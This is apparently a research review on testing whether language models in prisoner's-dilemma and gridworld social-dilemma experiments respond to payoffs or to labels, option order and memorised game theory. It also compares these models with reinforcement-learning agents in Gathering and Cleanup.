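The largest model in SILICA has 32 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer, so its failure rates are weak evidence about leading models. Most of the models in *GT-HarmBench* are larger, and nearly all of them cooperated in the bare harmony games, which suggests that fewer of them ignore incentives completely. But larger models also recognize more experiments, so they have more memorized material to recite.

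The result for reasoning comes from R1-Distill alone, which completed only part of the audit. R1-Distill differs from the other models in more than its reasoning training, so that training may not explain why its ultimatum threshold was in the right place. Several of the Qwen3 models have an optional reasoning mode, which Bin Tareaf switched off throughout. Running the same offers with that mode on and off would be a much better test, because nothing else about the model would change.

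Bin Tareaf worked alone, and no independent analyst checked the results. The plan and analysis code went online about three hours before the first recorded run, which made it harder to choose convenient measures afterwards. However, Bin Tareaf added the shuffled lists later, prompted by reading the transcripts, and most models had only a handful of runs with them. The complete transcripts are public, so other researchers can look for more cues like the fixed list.

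## A test that separates payoffs, wording and recall

Bin Tareaf made cooperation the dominant action in a famous dilemma but never swapped the labels "cooperate" and "defect". Ong swapped the labels but never made the act of cooperating dominant. Each test would detect a kind of player that the other misses. The table compares the main experiments by what they varied and what they kept the same.

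| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorè and Heydari | Story, order of the payoffs | Letters C and D, with C first | Whether letters, position or the goals in the stories drove the choices |
| Robinson and Burden | Topic, partner, world, option order | Intended payoffs, not shown as numbers | Whether the stories were dilemmas |
| *GT-HarmBench* | Story, visible numbers, type of game | Intended payoffs across formats | Concern for people outside the game |
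| Ong | Name, labels, meaning of the labels | "Cooperate" (or X) first in the list of options | Position, and what models do when cooperating is dominant |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | Name, stated equilibrium, payoff scale, labels | Payoff order of a dilemma | What models do when a word changes its meaning |
| Georgousis and colleagues | Labels, order of the payoffs | Instruction to maximize points | Word-following, since the new labels suggested the same actions |
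| Pal and colleagues | Chance of another round, cost of cooperating, goal | L as the cooperative option, always first | Position, and concern for the partner |
| *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* | Size of the numbers, language, character | Order of the payoffs | Whether models switch when another action pays more |
| Bin Tareaf | Story and labels together, numbers, dominant action, details of layout | The usual meaning of the words | Word-following |

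No row combines labels that change their meaning with payoffs that make cooperation dominant. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) marks each test case by whether the familiar strategy is also the best one. The same marking helps here, and a good test needs cases of both kinds.

### Four versions of one game

Suppose a model plays a single round against a stranger. Every version of the game uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell below lists what the model earns if the other player picks the first option, then what it earns if the other player picks the second.

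| Version | Name in the prompt | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | "Cooperate": 3 or 0 | "Defect": 5 or 1 |
| Neutral labels | None | X: 3 or 0 | Y: 5 or 1 |
| Swapped labels | Prisoner's Dilemma | "Cooperate": 1 or 5 | "Defect": 0 or 3 |
| Harmony payoffs | Prisoner's Dilemma | "Cooperate": 5 or 1 | "Defect": 3 or 0 |

Five hypothetical players each follow a simple rule. The payoff-maximizer wants the most points for itself, and the team player wants the highest total for the two players in the game. The word-follower picks "cooperate" wherever it appears. The reciter sees the words "Prisoner's Dilemma" and answers that defection is dominant. The fifth player picks whichever option is listed first.

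| Player | Named dilemma | Neutral labels | Swapped labels | Harmony payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-maximizer | Defect | Y | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Team player | Cooperate | X | Defect | Cooperate |
| Word-follower | Cooperate | No prediction | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Reciter | Defect | No prediction | Defect | Defect |
| First-option chooser | Cooperate | X | Cooperate | Cooperate |

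The next table lists the versions that are certain to separate each pair:

| | Team player | Word-follower | Reciter | First-option chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff-maximizer** | Named, neutral, swapped | Named | Swapped, harmony | Named, neutral |
| **Team player** | | Swapped | Named, harmony | Swapped |
| **Word-follower** | | | Named, swapped, harmony | None |
| **Reciter** | | | | Named, swapped, harmony |

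A model that picks "cooperate" because of the word and a model that picks whichever option is listed first make the same choices here, because "cooperate" always comes first. Listing "defect" first distinguishes them, so every version has to run in both orders. The order in which the prompt explains the payoffs should vary independently, since a model could favour the first rule as easily as the first option.

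The neutral version separates the fewest pairs, but it shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the game's name and wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama-3-8B cooperated in only 2 per cent of rounds of the named dilemma, which made it look like the most rational of the four models. When they presented the same payoffs and labels as an unnamed task, it cooperated in 51 per cent of rounds on average, with large swings between runs. Its defection seems to have depended on recognizing the game.

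The harmony version is needed only when a model mixes rules, because the named and swapped versions already separate every pair of single-rule players that it separates. In the named and swapped versions, a model that is selfish in half its runs and a team player in the other half looks the same as one that chooses at random. The difference score for Ong's experiment doesn't separate them either. With harmony payoffs, the mixed model cooperates every time and the random one half the time.

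One can also estimate how much each rule contributes. Let *n*, *s* and *h* be the shares of runs in which a model picks the word "cooperate" in the named, swapped and harmony versions. Only the reciter picks "defect" with harmony payoffs. The payoff-maximizer joins it in the named version, and the team player joins it in the swapped version. If every run follows one of the five rules, in the same proportions in each version, then the shares are:

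- 1 − *h* for reciting
- *h* − *n* for maximizing one's own points
- *h* − *s* for maximizing the total
- *n* + *s* − *h* for following the word or picking the first option

For example, rates of 60, 70 and 90 per cent would mean 10 per cent reciting, 30 per cent selfish play, 20 per cent team play and 40 per cent responding to the word or its position. If listing "defect" first lowered the rate in the named version from 60 to 45 per cent, position would account for 15 of those 40 points and the word for the other 25.

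A clearly negative share would show that the assumptions are wrong. The proportions might change between versions, for instance if swapped labels make a model read the payoffs more carefully. The formulas also give the same result for a random player as for one that recites half the time and follows the word half the time.

### Letting the partner move first

A player who picks the option with the largest number would make the same choices as a payoff-maximizer in all four versions. Changing the numbers would not separate the two as long as one action is dominant. A dominant action gives a higher payoff than the alternative against every move the partner could make, so the largest payoff always belongs to it.

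Snowdrift payoffs solve this if the model moves second. If T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, and the prompt states that the partner has already defected, cooperating earns the model 1 and defecting earns it 0. The largest payoff listed in the rules is still for defecting, but only against a partner who cooperates.

Moving second also removes any doubt about the partner's choice, as it did for the students in Ellingsen and colleagues' experiment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model should say what it would do if the partner cooperated and if the partner defected. A payoff-maximizer defects in both cases, and a team player cooperates in both. A player who dislikes coming out ahead may cooperate only if the partner did. The first mover's choice is less informative, because a selfish player may cooperate hoping the partner will cooperate in return.

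### Goals, numbers and comprehension

A team player's choices are not mistakes, so the test should state a goal in some runs. The experimenter can ask the model to maximize its own points in one set of runs and both players' total in another, and give no goal in a third. A model that can use the payoffs should switch from the payoff-maximizer's row to the team player's when the goal changes from its own points to the total. If it defects in the named dilemma under both goals, it is probably reciting a memorized answer. Each goal has to be worded the same way in every version of the game, because the goal itself can act as a cue, as it may have done when Pal and colleagues told models to maximize their own points.

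The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a hint that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) instead used 100, 65, 35 and 10, taken from a 2005 experiment in which people cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was no chance of another round and 38 per cent when the chance was three in four. These payoffs are less famous and allow comparison with human results, but they have been in print for two decades, so a model may have seen them in training too.

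Using random payoffs makes recall much harder, but it means giving up the benchmark. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models (2026)* reports training models on a new, randomly drawn payoff table at every step so that they could not memorize the games. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Qwen2.5-72B cooperated at most 1 per cent of the time in six random dilemmas with the labels Circle and Square, although it had cooperated in every round of the named dilemma.

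A separate test with rescaled payoffs, such as 11, 7, 3 and 1 (double each number and add one), checks whether the size of the numbers alone changes the choice. Size can't explain differences among the four versions above because they all use the same four numbers. The layout should vary too, since a bare table looks like a textbook problem. Affonso stated the payoffs as sentences because earlier work had found that tables had their own effects.

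None of this helps if the model has misread the rules. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, pointed out that almost any sequence of moves in a repeated dilemma could be a sensible strategy, so the moves alone do not show whether a model understood the game. So in every round of three 100-round games, they asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 questions with known answers. The questions covered the rules, such as the lowest payoff or the result of a given pair of moves, and the game's history, such as what had happened in a particular round or how many points a player had so far.

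The models answered most kinds of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Llama 2 had done much worse on questions about totals until the researchers added a running score to the prompt, which suggests that it could read the history but not add it up. A cooperation rate measured with the earlier prompt would have reflected both the model's strategy and its arithmetic errors.

An especially useful question in the four-version test is how many points the model gets if it picks "cooperate" and the other player picks "defect". The textbook answer is 0, but the right answer is 5 with swapped labels and 1 with harmony payoffs. A second question should be which option earns more points against each of the other player's moves, since a model may copy a number correctly and still fail to compare it with another. Both questions belong in a separate session, because asking them before the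 choice would draw the model's attention to the payoffs. A model that answers correctly can read the rules, but it may not have used them when it chose.

### Empty answers and small samples

Even a well-designed experiment can give wrong results if its software records answers incorrectly. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports such an error in its own study of seven models and 1,855 games. The study limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. Kimi K2 Thinking often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned an empty reply. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded each empty reply as a defection, and these made up 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves.

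The first release of the paper had reported "strategic defection timing" in Kimi K2 and a decline in cooperation over the game. Among real answers from all the models, however, cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent. In an auction, the program replaced unreadable answers with the bid that theory recommends, so a model that gave no answer appeared to bid perfectly.

Filling in missing answers with "defect" would look like recitation in the four-version test, and filling in the first option would look like position bias. The program should record these answers as missing and count them separately for each version. Excluding them from the analysis, as some studies do, can also mislead. If swapped labels take longer to reason through, more of those replies will reach the length limit before answering, and the remaining ones may be those with the least reasoning. When a quarter of the answers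 are missing and 60 per cent of the rest are cooperative, the true rate could be anywhere from 45 to 70 per cent.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had to reverse a result about framing. In one of their games, each player holds a secret number and may bluff by claiming a higher one. They had reported that two models stopped bluffing entirely when the instructions were more formal or more concise, but the analysis program had found no data for those conditions and printed zero. In the corrected results, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 per cent of the time under all three wordings when it held a low number. GPT-4o-mini went from 8 per cent under the original wording to 67 and 65 per cent under the others. The cause of this shift is still unclear, because only the original wording used the word "bluff" and the new wordings also displayed the permitted claims differently.

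The theoretical benchmark was also wrong. The researchers had compared the models with a bluffing rate of 34 per cent, calculated from payoffs that the program did not use. In the equilibrium the researchers found for the game that the models played, players with low numbers bluff two thirds of the time. An experimenter should work out the predictions from the final prompt, taking into account what it omits.

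Small samples are also a problem. Each pair of models in the audit played 10 to 18 matches per game, but by the researchers' own calculation it would take 356 matches to tell a 57 per cent win rate from an even one. Estimates of cooperation rates are also imprecise. With 100 runs in each of two versions, a difference between rates near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 20 runs each, as in Ong's experiment, the margin is about 31 points. If a model never defects in 20 runs, the result is still compatible with a true defection rate of 14 per cent.

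Running the same text more times does not show how a model would respond to a paraphrase. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a given text, and half of all possible wordings lead it to cooperate. With 10 wordings, the estimated cooperation rate has a standard error of 16 points, however many times the experimenter repeats each one. With 40 wordings, the standard error falls to 8 points.

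Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 descriptions for each of seven one-shot games. They fitted a formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs in some descriptions, then applied it to another description. They compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted directly to that description, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The average gap was 0.05 for choices between lotteries and about 0.20 for two-by-two games. Descriptions mattered most in the games that involve fairness and cooperation (public goods, ultimatum, dictator and trust), where the average gap was between 0.46 and 0.53. The measure gives the largest difference that any score could show, so a gap of 0.5 does not mean that half the choices changed.

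Wording can matter much less when a model reasons first and one action has a clearly higher payoff. *Do Language Models Mix? (2026)* tested 12 wordings of a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. When the model reasoned first and one action was clearly better, only 3 of 42 tests found a difference between the wordings, about as many as chance would produce. In one of the two roles, Gemma 4 gave the same answer in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 prompts, which is another reason to test new wordings rather than collect more replies to the same prompts.

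Forty wordings, each run ten times in each of four versions and two option orders, give 3,200 answers per model, about half as many as Lorè and Heydari collected. Each wording should appear in all four versions so that the experimenter can compare versions within a wording, which cancels out any quirk that affects all four versions equally.

### Why a written explanation is not enough

In the named dilemma, asking a model why it defected may not show whether it was maximizing its payoff or reciting a memorized answer. Textbooks print the proof that defection is dominant, so a model can recite the arithmetic along with the conclusion. Fontana and colleagues add that an explanation given afterwards may contain the same misunderstanding as the choice.

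Explanations are more informative in the swapped and harmony versions, where the correct payoffs differ from the textbook ones. A model that states the correct payoffs must have taken them from the prompt. It may still not have used them to choose its move, since some models in earlier experiments described one strategy and played another.

Asking a model to reason can also change its choice. Dong and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in choices between descriptions by about 80 per cent in two-by-two games, but increased it by 21 per cent in the ultimatum game. They suggest that reasoning can make a model focus on the payoffs or elaborate on the story. The test should therefore run all four versions with and without step-by-step reasoning.

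Measurements of a model's internal states also have limits. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the name of the game and made Llama-3-8B choose its most likely answer each time, its cooperation rose from 2 to 100 per cent, yet the provisional choices they read from its layers hardly changed. They took those readings on differently formatted prompts, which may explain part of the mismatch. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that recasting an abstract game as a chief executive's financial decision did not make readings of the models' internal representations consistently less accurate. This suggests that the models still represented the information after the story changed, but a model can represent information without using it in its choices.

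### When context should matter

A critic may object that the test rewards the wrong behaviour, because responding to the frame can show good judgement. People treat friends differently from competitors, and a model that ignored the difference would be a poor adviser.

Dong and colleagues state the opposite view precisely. They divide the features of every description into relevant ones, which affect how good the outcome is, and irrelevant ones, which don't. If each set of relevant features has exactly one best response, a model that responds differently to two descriptions with the same relevant features must be wrong at least once. The argument is valid, but it depends on which features count as relevant. Dong and colleagues treat it as irrelevant whether the prompt calls a player "Participant 365" or "Employee 47", but someone who is more generous to colleagues than to strangers might consider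 that difference relevant.

The same problem affects the analysis by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, who treat a business story and a story about friends as two descriptions of the same game. They estimate that the friends story raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points across Lorè and Heydari's models and games, and they take this shift as evidence that the models are less robust. But friendship gives the player information about what the partner is likely to do, and it may also give the player a reason to care about the partner's points.

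A frame can also give a player information about norms, such as an agreement to share supplies, or about third parties, such as patients in a drug trial. Changing the letters, option order or layout adds no such information. The selective robustness that Greiche and colleagues propose depends on this distinction, and an experimenter can test the effect of each kind of information separately.

If the friends story raises cooperation by making the partner seem trustworthy, it should have no effect once the model has seen the partner's move. If the model is accounting for effects on people outside the game, stating that nobody else gains or loses should weaken the effect. If it is following a norm such as keeping promises, stating that the players have made no promises should also weaken the effect. If the story still raises cooperation, the model may be giving weight to the friend's payoff,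 which an instruction to maximize its own points should override. An effect that persists through all of these changes is hard to defend as good judgement.

The experimenter should also measure how much cooperation shifts after changes that carry no information. If swapping X and Y moves cooperation by 15 points, a 15-point effect from the friends story is weak evidence that the model responded to friendship.

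The word "cooperate" is a borderline case, because a model trained to be helpful might treat it as a hint about what the experimenter wants, and the word could also suggest what the partner will pick. But in all four versions, the payoff-maximizer and the team player each have one option that is better whatever the partner does, so neither needs to guess the partner's move. Once the prompt states which of the two goals to pursue, the label gives no further reason to choose either option.

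## Comparing language models with gridworld agents

Language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning rarely play the same game, even when the games share a name. This makes it harder to use the trained agents as a standard for judging whether a language model cooperates because of the payoffs, although they are appealing for that purpose because they have no labels to follow and have not memorized game theory.

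### Cooperation over a thousand steps

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a small map and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but while one agent is out, the other can collect all the apples.

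At each of 1,000 steps, an agent receives a coloured image of the squares around it and picks one of eight actions: step in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire, or stand still. No single action amounts to cooperation or defection, since a shot at empty ground harms nobody and an agent may hold its fire only because its rival is out of reach. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated cooperation as a property of an agent's policy, the rule that links what it sees to what it does. They measured how often each agent fired while both were in play. They classed policies that seldom fired as cooperative, those that often fired as defecting, and some in between as neither. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for longer.

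The other standard game, Cleanup, comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough, and the river keeps getting dirtier. An agent gets no reward for cleaning, and anyone can eat the apples that grow as a result. Cooperating therefore means working without reward, rather than holding back as in Gathering. In some versions, an agent also loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam.

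### A payoff table from trained behaviour

The rules of Gathering do not state T, R, P and S, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them from play:

1. They trained some agents where apples were plentiful and hits removed a rival only briefly. These agents learned to fire little and served as cooperators.
2. They trained others where apples were scarce and removals long. These served as defectors.
3. They matched two agents for one episode. Two cooperators gave an estimate of R, two defectors an estimate of P, and a mixed pair estimates of T and S.
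4. They repeated this with new pairs until the averages settled, and did the same for each combination of apple supply and removal time.

Most of the combinations that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. T was higher than R because a defector could remove its rival and eat alone. P was higher than S because two defectors tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a cooperator facing a defector had none.

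The resulting payoff table depends on which policies were used to compute it. An agent trained among plentiful apples may be bad at finding scarce ones or dodging shots, which would lower S for reasons unrelated to cooperation. To produce defectors and cooperators for the 2018 Cleanup experiment, researchers prevented some agents from cleaning during training and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success, according to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025). The payoffs showed that Cleanup was a social dilemma for these agents, and the 2025 study found the same pattern in human players. In *SocialJax* (2025), a faster set of such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues trained cooperators on the whole team's reward and defectors on their individual rewards.

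A payoff table also leaves out how hard each policy is to carry out. In Leibo and colleagues' second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close when one catches it. Some versions of Wolfpack were also prisoner's dilemmas, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that defecting is the harder skill in Gathering, because an agent has to aim at a moving rival, while in Wolfpack the harder skill is hunting together. A cooperation rate from either game therefore partly measures ability.

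### Words return with the language model

Trained agents also have something like a frame. In Gathering, each agent sees itself in blue, its opponent in red and the apples in green. Turning the apples purple would not change the payoffs, but a trained agent would probably stop collecting them because it has never seen a purple apple. Its behaviour also depends on the map, the apple supply and the training settings, so it does not simply reflect which actions the payoffs favour.

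Language models usually get a text version of the same world. For *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) built software to translate Commons Harvest, a game about overharvesting apples, into text for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026), the models could choose an action called "immobilize". A trained agent has to discover what its beam does to others, whereas a language model can infer the effect from this name.

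Mao and Perrault also had a small model, Qwen3-4B, control seven agents in Cleanup by choosing one of nine lettered actions at each step. It chose FIRE_CLEAN in 95.8 per cent of 5,250 decisions, never turned to face the dirt, and earned no apples. Reinforcement learning with the same actions raised the share to 98.4 per cent. Mao and Perrault attribute this to the action's name, which evokes cleaning, but did not test another name. In a cooking game, the same model chose "east" about 59 per cent of the time, so it may settle on one action even when the name has no such association. Counting cleaning actions would make this team look almost perfectly cooperative, even though its cleaning produced no apples.

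### Eight language models in OpenSocialJax

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026), the largest recent test, ran eight language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in new versions of Cleanup and Commons Harvest. In Harvest, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. At the rates in the earlier *SocialJax*, regrowth takes an average of 40 steps with at least three apples nearby and 1,000 steps with one.

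The new versions hide some of the rules. In Cleanup, an agent has to pick up two tools in the right order before it can clean, and in Harvest an apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness. Each game has more than 57 million possible sets of hidden rules. Each team had five copies of the same model and played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, keeping notes between trials. Each model played on three maps per game.

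The Cleanup prompt places the agents in "a grid world called Clean Up" and states that "Cleaning the river helps everyone". The Harvest prompt does not name the game, but it states that a patch eaten bare "produces nothing for the rest of the trial". Both prompts state that only the model's own score counts. The random rules prevent a model from remembering which tools work, but it could still recognize the dilemma from these prompts and recall the usual advice. The researchers did not vary the names, labels or story.

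In nearly every Cleanup team, fewer agents shared the cleaning as the trials went on. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without entering the river, while another copy of the same model cleaned 49 squares and ate none, so an average cooperation rate for the model would describe neither agent. In Harvest, every team ran out of apples before the end of the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 13.5 points per agent compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. Its agents left apples to regrow at first, but in later trials most of them concluded that holding back did not benefit them because others stripped the patches anyway.

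These results do not show that the models misread the incentives. In separate runs, the researchers changed the agents' goal, not just the frame, by telling some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. In Harvest, the selfish agents earned more no matter how many of their teammates cooperated, so the payoffs favour stripping the patches if a player is selfish. In Cleanup, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in an entirely selfish team, because no apples grow unless someone cleans. Cleanup therefore has the structure of Snowdrift, and even a selfish agent has a reason to clean when nobody else will.

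This complicates the most striking result, which came from a team of five different models. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped, and Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. Guo, Fang and colleagues conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain the river by giving up some of its own reward. Showing that Claude gave up reward would require knowing what it would have earned in the same team if it had stopped cleaning, which might have been even less. The experiment also doesn't compare the models with trained agents. The only player that isn't a language model is a scripted one, used in Harvest, that eats apples as soon as it can.

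### Models that write the players' code

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for Python programs to play Gathering and Cleanup. Ten agents ran the same program for 1,000 steps, and the model then revised it three times based on the results.

The prompt begins "You are an expert game-theoretic AI", describes the task as a "Sequential Social Dilemma (the Gathering game)" and offers ready-made functions, including one called "exploitative_action". These terms give the model a strong cue to recall published work. Gallego kept this wording fixed and varied the feedback between revisions. In one condition, the model received only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

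In Cleanup, the extra scores raised the team's reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 for Gemini and from 1.14 to 1.37 for Claude. Gallego's explanation is that too little and too much cleaning can produce the same average reward, and the extra scores show which has happened. In Gathering, the extra scores barely changed the reward, but a program written with them never fires, while one written without them contains rules for chasing and shooting rivals. The word "peace", which the feedback defines as the "absence of aggressive beaming", may by itself have discouraged firing. Naming the measures A, B, C and D and defining them neutrally would help separate the effect of the information from that of the wording.

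Gallego did include a trained agent, but the comparison provides little evidence about cooperation. In Gathering, Gemini's programs earned 4.59 points per step with the extra scores, while agents trained with a simple form of reinforcement learning earned 0.77. The programs could read the position of every agent and apple and use ready-made code to find the shortest route. The trained agents received seven simplified facts about their surroundings and trained for 1,000 episodes. They also had a different goal, which combined their own reward with the group's average and penalized firing.

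Running the same program on every agent also removes the dilemma. No agent can defect against a cooperator, so even a selfish programmer should choose cooperation. In a follow-up study, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) acknowledges that a shared program turns the dilemma into a joint scheduling problem.

The follow-up has a more useful comparison because it varied the objective. Claude Opus 4.6 redesigned the program-writing model's prompts and tools to maximize either the total reward or the reward of the worst-off agent. It added an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a cleaning rota, in every run where the goal was to help the worst-off agent and in none where the goal was total reward. Its instructions did not suggest such a mechanism, so this is good evidence that the goal influenced the design.

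### What has to match

The designs differ in at least five ways that could affect cooperation:

| | Trained agents in Gathering | Models choosing each move in *OpenSocialJax* | Programs written by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Image of nearby squares | Text map of nearby squares, most of the rules, notes | The whole map and every agent's position |
| Horizon | 1,000 steps, after 40 million steps of training | Five trials of up to 400 steps | 1,000 steps, with three revisions |
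| Partners | One other learning agent | Four copies, or four other models | Nine copies of the same program |
| Objective | Own apples, with later ones worth less | Own apples | Average reward per agent |
| Actions | Single steps, turns and shots | Single steps, turns and shots, with a description of what each would do | Any permitted code, with route-finding supplied |

For a fair comparison, the language model and the trained agent need the same information about the current game. If the prompt explains how apples regrow, the trained agent needs enough practice to learn it. An experimenter can't erase what a language model has read, but can leave out the game's name, use neutral labels and test separately whether the model recognizes the game.

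A language model and a gridworld agent can have different horizons even when they play the same number of steps. Leibo and colleagues' agents discounted future rewards by 1 per cent per step, so an apple 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent of its value, and one 400 steps away for less than 2 per cent. A language model told to maximize its total score should count both in full. It therefore has more reason to let a patch regrow than a trained agent with that discount rate, even if the two are equally selfish.

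Language models and gridworld agents should also face the same partners, preferably scripted ones that do not adapt. Claude showed restraint in Harvest when playing with copies of itself but not with other models, so its behaviour among copies is a poor guide to how it would play against trained agents.

The objective can matter even more. In *SocialJax*, teams scored 0 in Cleanup when each agent was trained only on the apples it ate itself. When a teammate's apple counted half as much as an agent's own, the team scored 1,780. When it counted fully, the score fell to 970, perhaps because agents could no longer tell which of their actions had earned the reward. A prompt could give a language model the same objective by stating that each apple a teammate eats adds half a point to its score, which would be much more precise than telling it to care about the group.

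Mao and Perrault show how much the available actions can change the result. Their untrained model earned nothing in Commons Harvest when it had to choose single steps. When it could choose an apple from a menu and other software handled the movement, the team averaged about 77 apples. A trained agent should get the same menu, or the comparison will mostly measure navigation.

### Comparing responses instead of rates

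A trained agent's cooperation rate and a language model's may not mean the same thing. Suppose a trained agent fires in 10 per cent of steps when apples are plentiful and 40 per cent when they are scarce, while a language model that is reluctant to choose an action called "zap" fires in 2 and 8 per cent. The language model looks far more peaceful by the raw rates, but both fire four times as often when apples are scarce, so they may be responding to scarcity in much the same way. Comparing each player's rates across the two conditions removes influences that are equally strong in both, including much of the effect of a label.

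The size of the response still depends on the scale, since the trained agent's rate rises by 30 percentage points and the language model's by only 6. The point at which each player stops cleaning is easier to compare. To find it, an experimenter could keep the partners fixed and raise the penalty for cleaning from zero to one apple in small steps. Both stopping points would be measured in apples, so nobody would have to decide how many shots in Gathering equal one choice of "defect" in a payoff table. Pal and colleagues ran a text version of this test, a series in which cooperating reduces a player's payoff by increasing amounts.

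A player that always chooses the same action has no switching point. If Qwen3-4B chooses FIRE_CLEAN almost every time, its failure to react to a new cost could mean either that incentives don't affect its choices or that it can't play the game.

A language model can also read about a payoff that a gridworld agent would have to learn. If apples become worth 2 points instead of 1 after training ends, an agent that sees only the map cannot know this and has to train again, perhaps for millions of steps. A language model can respond to one new sentence in its prompt. To make the task more similar, the experimenter could let the language model discover the new value by playing, as *OpenSocialJax* does with the values of its apples.

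Differences in skill can look like differences in motivation. An agent that cannot hit a moving rival will not become much more aggressive when apples run short, however strong the incentive. The experimenter can test whether the agent has this skill by rewarding hits directly in a separate run. If it still misses, its peaceful behaviour in the main game is weak evidence of how it responds to payoffs.

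Recall is a problem here too. Leibo and colleagues reported in 2017 that scarcity makes agents aggressive, and a language model that recognizes Gathering could reproduce this result without considering the payoffs. The test therefore needs a version of the game in which the published pattern is wrong. For example, apples could be scarce while each shot carries a penalty larger than the value of the extra apples it might win. A model would then shoot if it repeated the published result but not if it followed the payoffs. The trained agents would have to learn this version from scratch, because agents trained without the penalty might keep shooting.
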